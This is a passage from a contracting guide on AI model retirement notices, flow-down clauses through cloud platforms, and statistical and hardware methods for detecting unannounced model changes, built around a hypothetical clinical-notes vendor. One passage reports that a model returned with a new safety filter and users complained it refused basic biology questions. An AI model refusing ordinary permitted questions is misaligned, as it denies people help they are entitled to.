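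Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make old models available again one day. Temporary access to a retired model is therefore technically possible, but Anthropic hasn't promised it to anyone, so NoteCo can't rely on it.

These arguments justify retiring old models, but they are weaker reasons to refuse 90 days' notice, since a provider can announce a retirement earlier without running the model for longer. Earlier notice would require the provider to commit to a date sooner, which would leave it somewhat less free to reassign its computers.

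### A sample clause

NoteCo could propose this text for its order form:

> (1) "Significant Change" means (a) changing the weights served under the Snapshot's identifier, pointing that identifier to another model, or retiring the Snapshot; (b) a change to safety filters, routing, numerical precision, hidden instructions, default settings or accepted request settings, if the Provider expects, or its tests show, that the change will alter answers or cause failures in the Intended Use; or (c) a result on the Agreed Test worse than the threshold in Schedule 2, unless the Buyer's changes caused it. (2) The Provider will serve the Snapshot with unchanged weights at least until the earliest retirement date stated in this order. (3) The Provider will email both addresses in Schedule 3 at least 90 days before a change under (1)(a) and 14 days before a change under (1)(b). Posting on a web page is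 not notice. (4) Each notice will list every affected identifier and alias, and state the date, the reason, what will change, the Provider's relevant test results and any new limitation. (5) For the 90 days before a change under (1)(a), the Provider will keep both the Snapshot and one named replacement available to the Buyer. (6) If the Buyer reports a result under (1)(c), the Provider will state within two business days what it has changed since the Buyer's last satisfactory test. If one of those changes caused the result, the Provider will reverse it for the Buyer within five business days. (7) The Provider may give shorter notice only as far as reasonably necessary to obey a law or government order, to prevent serious and imminent harm, or to correct an error. It will notify the Buyer the same day, name the exception it relies on and, where the law allows, offer another model that the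 Buyer has approved. A model that returns with different safeguards has undergone a Significant Change. (8) The minimum commitment falls in proportion to any period in which a Significant Change leaves the Buyer without a model it has approved. Within 60 days of notice of a Significant Change, or of reporting a result under (1)(c), the Buyer may end this order, receive a refund of unused prepaid fees and pay no unused commitment. (9) This clause prevails over the Provider's standard terms and policies.

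Paragraph 4 requires exact identifiers because providers' notices can contain mistakes. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed developers a long list of models it planned to shut down. A thread on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, records several problems. The email included a model that OpenAI wasn't retiring and another that had already stopped working in March. It also named the alias "gpt-4-turbo" without saying what would happen to the snapshot behind it. Developers with fine-tuned models found OpenAI's stated reasons, reliability and simpler model selection, inadequate.

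Paragraph 5 names one replacement because recommendations can change during the notice period. After OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would retire GPT-5, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement. By November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would have had to decide whether to start again with the newer model. Requiring parallel access for the whole 90 days is also stricter than GSA's clause, which requires only reasonable efforts.

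The addresses in Schedule 3 should reach at least two people, including someone with authority to end the contract. As a backup, NoteCo's software can query OpenAI's API each day for the "shutdown_date" field, which shows a model's retirement date if OpenAI has set one.

Providers will object most to paragraph 6. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in a day because it did so for everyone. Reversing a filter or routing change for NoteCo alone would be much harder, particularly if the change improved answers for others. NoteCo could stop requiring the provider to reverse changes and keep the explanation and the right to leave. It could also accept 60 days' notice under paragraph 3 if the earliest retirement date in paragraph 2 is binding, because it could then start work before the notice arrived.

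### Testing the exceptions on the June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

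No notice period could have helped, so a clause without an exception for legal orders would have put Anthropic in breach for obeying the government. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If the exception excused the provider only "to the extent the law requires", an American company whose staff were all US citizens could argue that Anthropic should have kept serving it.

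Paragraph 7 uses "reasonably necessary", which probably covers what Anthropic did. NoteCo has little reason to insist on stricter wording, because it doesn't know the nationality of every clinician who uses its software and its Irish customers would have lost access anyway. A defence contractor that already checks its staff's citizenship might want the stricter version, with a promise to vouch for its own users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

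The exception removes only the advance notice, so the provider still has to offer an approved alternative. Anthropic could have done this because its other models kept working. NoteCo would need to have tested one of them already, so it should keep its previous snapshot approved as a backup for as long as the provider offers it. NoteCo couldn't have finished testing Fable 5 within three days of its release and wouldn't have been using it with patients, but a similar order could just as suddenly remove a model it had relied on for months.

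The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. If NoteCo had no approved alternative for 19 days, paragraph 8 would reduce its $600,000 annual commitment by about $31,000.

Fable 5 came back under the same name with a new safety filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique that had worried the government in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and flagged requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the model now also refused basic biology questions.

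A definition based only on weights or model names would not have covered this change. Anthropic had a good reason to install the filter quickly, since it was part of resolving the government's concern, and it had no older version to offer alongside for comparison. But the urgency didn't make the filtered model safe for clinical notes. Under the last sentence of paragraph 7, NoteCo could treat the returning model as changed and test it before using it again. If NoteCo had no other approved model, its commitment would stay reduced in the meantime.

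Anthropic could fairly object to bearing that cost, since it disagreed with the order and lost revenue itself. For interruptions shorter than 30 days, NoteCo could let the provider extend the contract by the length of the interruption instead of reducing the commitment. The provider would keep the full $1.2 million of a two-year deal, and NoteCo would have more time to spend it.

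## Buying through a cloud platform or software vendor

A notice clause in NoteCo's order form would protect only its American business, because NoteCo serves its Irish customers through a cloud platform.

Each company between the provider and the final customer weakens the provider's promise, because it can't safely promise its own customers more than its supplier has promised it. If the provider gives the platform 60 days' notice and the platform owes NoteCo only 14, NoteCo has no claim against either of them for the other 46 days. If the provider's notice is late, the platform might have a claim, but it sells dozens of other models and may see no point in a dispute over one. The hospital that depends on the model has no contract with the provider or the platform.

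Even a cloud customer that has a contract with the developer may get little from it. Companies that use Claude through Bedrock accept a version of Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic states in its service-specific terms that it "is not responsible for Marketplace Platforms" and that changes to those platforms may materially affect the customer's use. New prices on the platforms take effect no later than 30 days after posting. Microsoft leaves partners to support and maintain the models they provide in Foundry.

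### Where a notice loses days

Anthropic emails customers of its own API about model retirements. It tells customers of cloud platforms, including platforms that Anthropic operates, to check which retirement dates apply instead of relying on an email.

Suppose NoteCo's Irish software ran on DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that offers models from several developers. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* provides for an email 14 days before a model's retirement. If Anthropic gave its minimum 60 days' notice, the news might travel like this:

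| Day | Event | Days left | Duty to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anthropic announces the retirement | 60 | Anthropic emails only users of its own API |
| 46 | DigitalOcean emails NoteCo | 14 | DigitalOcean's policy, which it can adjust |
| 49 | NoteCo's engineer tells a manager, who writes to the hospitals | 11 | NoteCo's hospital contracts |
| 53 | A hospital's IT department tells the clinicians | 7 | None in any of these contracts |
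| 60 | Requests to the model fail | 0 | |

NoteCo would break its promise to give the hospitals thirty days' notice even if it wrote to them immediately, and its clinicians would have graded only half of their test notes by the time the model stopped. DigitalOcean may adjust its notice periods to fit the schedules of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the actual notice could be longer or shorter. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* gives customers of its data platform 30 or 90 days' notice.

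An intermediary can also drop a model that the developer still sells. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic doesn't expect to retire that model before 30 June 2027. A vendor that had promised only to forward Anthropic's notices would not have had to tell customers about the earlier date.

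### Retirement rules on the three large platforms

AWS changed its retirement rules for models launched on Bedrock from 7 September 2026. For these models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period (the "Legacy period") of six months in most cases and 45 days in the rest. Each model's information page on Bedrock, called its card, shows which period applies and, for some models, the earliest date AWS may retire the model. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance, and has no separate minimum on Bedrock.

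NoteCo should read the model card before its engineers build anything. Six months' notice would give it time to complete even the 90-day process that the large hospital group requires, but 45 days' notice would leave it 13 days short of the 58 it needs for its ordinary customers.

| Platform | Notice | Minimum life | When the model retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, launched from 7 September 2026 | Six months or 45 days | Date on the model card, where there is one | Requests fail |
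| Bedrock, launched earlier | At least six months | 12 months | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud, partner models | Usually six months in practice | None stated | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 30 days for previews | Normally 18 months for generally available models | Standard deployments move to a newer version |

Older Bedrock models can cost more before they retire. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lets the developer raise the price after at least three months of the notice period, and AWS must tell customers in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 entered its notice period on 8 October 2026, so Anthropic can charge more for it from 8 January 2027 until it retires on 8 April. A buyer with a fixed budget should ask for a price limit that lasts until retirement.

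Once the notice period begins, AWS accepts no new customers for the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A company that keeps an old snapshot as a backup could lose it unexpectedly. NoteCo would have to send the backup a few test requests every week or so to be sure it still had access.

Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, as it stood in June 2026, shows about six months between announcement and shutdown for most partner models. But Google Cloud gave users of Claude 3 Opus only 32 days, from 30 June to 1 August 2025, while Anthropic kept the model running on its own API until January 2026. Google also revised the retirement dates of several of its own Gemini models on 14 September 2026, and listed the change in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

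### One model, five retirement dates

Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model from 2024, stopped at different times depending on where a customer had bought it.

| Where | Notice period began | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Google Cloud | 23 February 2026 | 23 August 2026 | 181 |
| Bedrock in Ireland and most other regions | 10 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 184 |
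| Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore | 10 October 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 34 |
| Bedrock in Canada | 15 October 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 43 |

The last two periods are much shorter than the six months that AWS promises for older models. AWS gives no reason in its table. Customers in those regions kept the model longest and may have had other warnings, but any who relied on the six-month rule would have had less time than they expected.

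To find a model's retirement date, a customer needs to know which of the cloud company's services it is using and sometimes how it deployed the model. Anthropic's dates apply to "Claude Platform on AWS", which Anthropic runs, but not to Bedrock, which AWS runs. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's support site, one OpenAI model has two retirement dates on Azure, 31 March or 1 October 2026, depending on how the customer deployed it.

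These differences can give a buyer more time with a model. If NoteCo had used Claude Sonnet 4.5, its American service would have lost the model on 30 November 2026, while its Irish service could have kept it on Bedrock for another 129 days. A company that used only Anthropic's API could in principle have moved to Bedrock for the extra time, but only if it started there within eight days of Anthropic's announcement, before AWS stopped accepting new customers for the model.

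A cloud platform can also schedule a model's retirement earlier than the developer does. In June 2026, Microsoft listed 14 October as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 in Foundry. On that same day, OpenAI told its own customers that they could use the model until January.

### When the platform chooses the replacement

AWS doesn't move Bedrock customers to newer models, so a customer that ignores every warning gets errors. Microsoft automatically upgrades standard deployments in Foundry, one region at a time, on a schedule it publishes in advance. The upgrade can arrive before the new version is separately available in a region, so customers might be unable to test it there first. Microsoft also upgrades preview deployments when the finished model comes out, with at least 30 days' notice.

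Microsoft describes three upgrade settings for its US government cloud. A customer can refuse automatic upgrades, accept each new default version as it appears, or upgrade only when the current version expires. If the customer refuses, the deployment returns errors once its model version is retired. Errors would be better for NoteCo than an untested model, because its engineers would notice them at once, while the model might omit allergies from notes that look normal. NoteCo should confirm that its own deployment lets it refuse automatic upgrades. Microsoft also says that provisioned deployments, for which the customer reserves capacity, don't upgrade automatically in the government cloud.

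Software vendors make similar decisions for their customers. In spring 2026, Microsoft moved AI agents that customers had built in its Copilot Studio from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of Microsoft's notice, gives the testing period as 30 April to 30 May. Customers could postpone the move once, for 30 days, by changing a setting before 30 May. Anthropic kept selling Sonnet 4.5 for another six months, so a customer watching only Anthropic's dates would have missed the change.

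### How Windsurf's customers lost Claude

Windsurf sold a programming tool that let developers choose between models from several companies. In early June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company. Windsurf had some capacity from other suppliers, but not enough for all its users.

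Windsurf immediately removed direct access to Anthropic's models for free and trial users. Paying users kept the models but faced possible shortages, and Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Neither group had a contract with Anthropic for the access they used through Windsurf, so any notice Anthropic owed was owed to Windsurf.

Anthropic had a commercial reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. News had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. A company can reasonably decline to supply a rival, but Windsurf was still independent at the time, and OpenAI never bought it. Google instead licensed Windsurf's technology and hired some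 of its staff, as *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported on 11 July. By 16 July, all paying Windsurf users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

Windsurf was a sizeable customer, with annual revenue that had reached $100 million by April, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025). Its contract with Anthropic isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke it. Anthropic's standard terms now require thirty days' notice to end a contract without cause, but reducing a customer's capacity may not count as ending the contract.

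Cursor, a competing programming tool, got more time because its contract covered a change of ownership. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the tool on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that a custom agreement let the company cancel within a limited period after such a change, and that it gave the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It also withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor, so developers who wanted to use Astra there got no transition period.

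European law would not have filled the gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

### A sample flow-down clause

A flow-down clause obliges an intermediary to obtain the same promise from its own supplier. The large hospital group could propose this text for its contract with NoteCo, which is the "Vendor" here:

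> (1) "Model Supplier" means the developer of any model in the Software and every company through which the Vendor obtains it. "Supplier Notice" means any email, published date or release note in which a Model Supplier announces that it will retire, replace, restrict or materially change that model. (2) Schedule 4 lists each model, its Model Suppliers, the platform, region and deployment type, the notice the Vendor is entitled to, and any right a Model Supplier has to stop supplying the Vendor, including after a change in the Vendor's ownership. The Vendor will keep the list current. (3) The Vendor will obtain from its direct supplier a promise to give at least 90 days' notice before retiring or replacing a model, and will require that supplier to obtain the same promise from its own supplier. If the Vendor cannot do so, it will tell the Buyer before signing this agreement. (4) The Vendor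 will check its Model Suppliers' schedules and release notes at least weekly, and will send the Buyer each Supplier Notice within two business days of receiving or finding it. (5) The Vendor will not use a replacement model in the Buyer's service, including one that a platform installs automatically, until the Buyer has approved it. (6) The Vendor will keep one Buyer-approved alternative model from a different developer available, and will switch to it if the main model becomes unavailable or if the Buyer reasonably asks. (7) The Vendor is not liable for short notice from a Model Supplier if the Vendor has complied with this clause. The Buyer may stop paying for any feature that has no approved model, and may end this agreement with a refund of unused fees if the feature has none for more than 30 days.

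NoteCo can't force anyone to give it the promise in paragraph 3. Trade associations raised the same problem when they objected to GSA's flow-down terms. But NoteCo can choose what it buys. In Ireland it could limit itself to Bedrock models with a six-month notice period, which would cover the 90 days. For its American customers, it would need the longer notice in its own order form. If the provider refused, NoteCo would have to tell the hospital group that it had only 60 days.

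Paragraph 2 covers the risk that Windsurf's and Cursor's customers faced. NoteCo may object that its supply contracts are confidential, but it could disclose the notice period and whether there is a cancellation right without showing the contracts.

### Alternatives to a flow-down

In a side letter, the provider makes a short promise directly to the hospital group, which could then enforce it without NoteCo's help. This is legally the strongest option and the hardest to get. The provider doesn't know how the hospitals use the software, earns nothing extra from them and would expect every other vendor's customers to ask for the same letter. The letter would generally need to give the provider something in return to be binding in Ireland or the United States, although Irish law lets the parties use a deed instead. A national health service might get a side letter, but a single clinic would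 do better to ask that the provider also send its notices to the clinic, without taking on any new liability.

Forwarding notices takes a vendor almost no effort, so even a small clinic can expect a vendor to agree to do it. However, this duty doesn't extend the notice period. In the DigitalOcean example, NoteCo would have 14 days. If it took the two business days that the sample clause allows for forwarding, the clinic would have 12 days left, or 10 if a weekend fell in between. The forwarding period also has to be short, because a vendor in Windsurf's position with five business days to forward the notice could have complied after the models had gone. The clause should name a person at the vendor who receives the platform's messages. In 2025, Microsoft sent its Azure retirement notices from an unmonitored mailbox to people with particular roles on the customer's account, and a vendor's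 own customers would not normally be among them.

The right to switch models is the only one of these protections that still works when nobody upstream gives any warning. It is also expensive, because maintaining a second approved model would roughly double the testing that NoteCo's clinicians do, and NoteCo will want the hospital group to pay part of the cost. A second model from the same developer might behave more like the main one and take less time to adapt. That would have been enough during the government's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic's other models kept working. But it would have been little use to Windsurf, which Anthropic wasn't supplying directly with the newer Claude models either.

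Some buyers can avoid the problem by opening their own account with the provider and connecting it to the vendor's software. Windsurf's users could still use Claude this way after Anthropic cut off Windsurf's own access, though some told reporters it was more expensive and complicated. A hospital group with its own account would receive the provider's emails directly, but it would also have to sign the provider's health-data terms, pay a second bill and take over the negotiations it had left to NoteCo.

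## Checking whether the model has changed

A notice clause doesn't help with changes that the provider fails to notice or report, such as Anthropic's misrouting of requests in 2025. NoteCo can look for unannounced changes itself by saving the model's answers and comparing them with later ones.

### A fixed test on a schedule

The simplest method is to send the same cases to the model at regular intervals, with the same instructions and settings, and have clinicians grade the drafts. NoteCo should save every draft, so that clinicians can grade new ones mixed with a sample of old ones without knowing which is which. Otherwise a clinician who has become stricter could make the model look worse. NoteCo should also spread the requests over several days, because some serving faults are intermittent.

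Suppose a draft passes only if a clinician would sign it without edits, and 92% pass in March. NoteCo wants to know if the rate falls to 88%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (the power). If it uses different consultations each time, the number of cases it needs in each period is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 880

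In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two pass rates, and 0.04 is the fall in the pass rate. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more cases.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 86% | About 425 |
| 92% | 88% | About 880 |
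| 92% | 90% | About 3,200 |
| 99% | 95% | About 280 |
| 99% | 98% | About 2,300 |

With 400 different consultations in each period, NoteCo would have only about a 47% chance of noticing the fall from 92% to 88%.

Reusing the same cases can reduce the number needed, because an easy consultation usually passes both times and a hard one often fails both times. NoteCo can then compare only the cases whose result changed. If 6% of cases pass in March and fail in June, and 2% do the reverse, the pass rate still falls by four points, but about 390 cases are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller when more results change. If about 18% changed, as they would in two unrelated samples, reusing the cases would not reduce the number needed.

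Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the model never changes, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the tests are independent, four a year have about a 19% chance of raising at least one, and weekly tests about 93%. NoteCo could divide the 5% among its four tests and run each at the 1.25% level, but it would then need about 555 reused cases instead of 390. Or it could wait for a second run to confirm any alarm. If the two runs are independent, this would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 400 each time NoteCo tests, but it would also cut the chance of detecting the real fall to 64%.

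Clinicians take four weeks to grade 400 notes, so even quarterly tests would occupy them for 16 weeks a year. NoteCo therefore needs a quicker check to run between graded tests.

### What a changed result proves

NoteCo can't tell from different answers alone what the provider changed, or whether it changed anything that matters to NoteCo. It would need one kind of evidence to show that the provider is running different weights, another to show that the provider has altered the serving stack, and another to show that the model has become worse at clinical notes.

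| Finding | Proof | What NoteCo can establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights | The provider's records, or attestation by secure hardware | That the answers are consistent with a different model |
| Different serving stack | Records showing the same weights with a different filter, route or precision | That the answers have changed |
| Worse clinical notes | A graded test with enough cases | The whole finding |

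*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three unofficial resellers with the developers' own APIs. It used fingerprinting, which involves sending a model chosen questions and matching the answers to a database of known models. In 11 of 24 cases, the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one the reseller advertised.

At all three resellers, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's API. The researchers couldn't establish why. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A buyer that asked only science questions might never have noticed the substitution. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 43% on difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 45%. On competition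 mathematics it scored only 3%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini.

NoteCo could use the same design to compare its cloud platform with the provider's own API, since it can reach the model through either. It should send invented consultations to both, so that no Irish patient's record goes to the American service. Different results would show that the services differ, but the platform might have a legitimate reason, such as an extra filter.

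NoteCo wouldn't need to know the reason to rely on its notice clause, which also covers a worse result on the agreed test.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A buyer can detect a change without grading anything. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a statistical comparison between two sets of outputs. In their main experiments, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked a model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They collected about ten continuations of each passage from each of two sources. For every pair of answers to the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token, and then calculated:

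*D* = average matches within source A + average matches within source B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 10. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10), or 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value of 4 or more, the sources probably differ.

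With ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77% against alterations such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. When Gao and colleagues tested a model with three sets of prompts, they cut the allowed false-alarm rate for each set to a third. NoteCo would also have to lower the rate for each test if it tested repeatedly.

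For Llama, the researchers could run a trusted copy of the model and use it as the reference. Nobody outside the provider can do that with a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6. NoteCo can use the provider's earlier answers as the reference instead, but it has to collect them as soon as it adopts a snapshot. The test would then show whether the service had changed since that day, but it wouldn't show whether it had been the right model to begin with.

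A large difference in wording may not mean worse work. On a coding test, the measured distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy, so NoteCo should treat a positive result as a reason to run its graded test early.

### Why an honest service can look like a substitute

A dishonest provider can make substitution hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods against simulated attempts to evade them. They trained classifiers on thousands of answers from models and from lower-precision versions of the same models, but the classifiers did no better than guessing at telling the two apart. Public benchmarks also helped little, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its lower-precision version scored 77.8%.

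Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a simulated provider used a lower-precision model for only 20% of requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. NoteCo's private consultations would be much harder to recognise, particularly if NoteCo mixed them with its ordinary requests.

An honest service can also look as if it has changed its model. Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most likely token every time, which should make the answers repeatable, but their own copies never produced exactly the same answers as the commercial services across 100 queries. Differences in hardware and software can change some tokens. Temperature, hidden instructions and penalties for repeating words also alter answers, even when the weights stay the same.

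Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a method in October that tries to separate these ordinary settings from substitution. It relies on the fact that a setting usually shifts all the answers a little, but an occasional substitute produces a few very unusual ones. The auditor works in three steps:

1. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model over each answer and measures how surprising its tokens are. The score is *z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
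2. The auditor finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects the whole batch.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers collected 143,955 responses from 26 services that they classed as ordinary and honest, and from six other models that they mixed in to simulate cheating. The method wrongly flagged an honest service in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method was much less reliable, detecting it between 0% and 69% of the time. NoteCo would have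 most reason to worry about this kind of quiet switch between neighbouring versions.

The limit depends heavily on which legitimate settings the auditor thinks to include. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition and similar penalties, they wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers. The method also flagged a service that openly added its own hidden instructions, in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. A flag from this method would therefore be too weak a basis for NoteCo to accuse a cloud platform of substituting another model.

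The method also needs the weights of the advertised model. They were available for the Qwen and Gemma models in the study, but for a closed model only the provider, or an expert it trusts with the weights, could run the audit.

### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely next tokens. These reveal small changes that would not be visible in the text alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and requested a single token in reply. They averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests and compared it with the average over the next 24.

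In laboratory tests, this approach could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, but none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. They asked some providers for an explanation. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the suspected changes were real.

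The method doesn't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also requires the provider to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. In a March 2025 comparison by Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned up to 20 log probabilities per token and Anthropic returned none.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same research group that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero, the model switches between the two because of small variations in the computation. A slight change to the weights can make the model choose the same one every time. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts, then requested three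 more answers to each prompt every day.

Checks over 23 days detected eight lasting changes among 53 services. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents a year per service.

NoteCo might not be able to copy this method. The researchers searched for near-ties on 131 services and found them on 78%, but they had excluded any service that charged more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. GPT-6 Sol costs $6 by the same measure. The search also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. NoteCo also couldn't set the temperature to zero on Anthropic's October 2026 API version.

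If either method works on NoteCo's snapshot, NoteCo could run it every day for almost no money. NoteCo would start a graded test when the signal shifted and stayed shifted. If neither method works, NoteCo could run Gao and colleagues' comparison each week.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware could show which weights a provider is running without revealing them. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator can't secretly alter. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software or weights changes. It then signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. NoteCo would check the signature and compare the hash with the one it received when it adopted the snapshot.

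Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With only one request at a time, it produced about 15% fewer tokens per second. A frontier model runs across many chips, so these figures are only a rough guide to the slowdown OpenAI or Anthropic would see.

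Besides buying suitable chips, providers would need to run an attestation service, publish a hash for each snapshot, and let outsiders check the software that loads the weights. Cai and colleagues think this requires open-source components, which a company that treats its serving software as a trade secret would resist. A provider that used several kinds of chip would need a system for each, and it would have to explain a new hash after every routine software update.

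Even then, attestation would prove only that the provider was running the recorded software and weights. In August 2025, it would have confirmed that Anthropic was running the faulty code it had just installed, so a buyer would still need to test the notes. A company of NoteCo's size can't realistically make attestation a condition of signing, but it can ask for the hashes alone. These would be the provider's own statement, not independent proof, but a false statement would be hard to explain as a mistake.

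### Whether the terms allow these tests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for evaluating outputs, so an ordinary accuracy test is clearly acceptable. Neither company's list of restrictions mentions benchmarking. Customers need to be more careful about the restrictions on reverse engineering and competing products.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. Comparing this month's answers with last month's doesn't appear to fall under either description. Fingerprinting comes closer to the definition because it is meant to identify the model behind the service. Using log probabilities to reconstruct part of the weights would almost certainly be a breach. Anthropic forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate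 the Services" but doesn't define the phrase, so its scope is more open to dispute.

Both companies also restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. A small classifier that recognises a model's style is not a realistic competitor, and OpenAI expressly allows customers to build classifiers from its outputs if they don't distribute or sell them. But NoteCo couldn't give its API key to an outside testing company, because OpenAI forbids customers to transfer keys to third parties. The tester would need its own login under NoteCo's account.

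Asking for permission is justified because either company may suspend a customer that breaches these restrictions, and OpenAI also removes the customer's protection against claims for indirect losses. NoteCo should also check the agreement that has applied since January 2026 and its cloud platform's terms, which may add further restrictions.

### A sample clause

NoteCo could propose this text for its order form:

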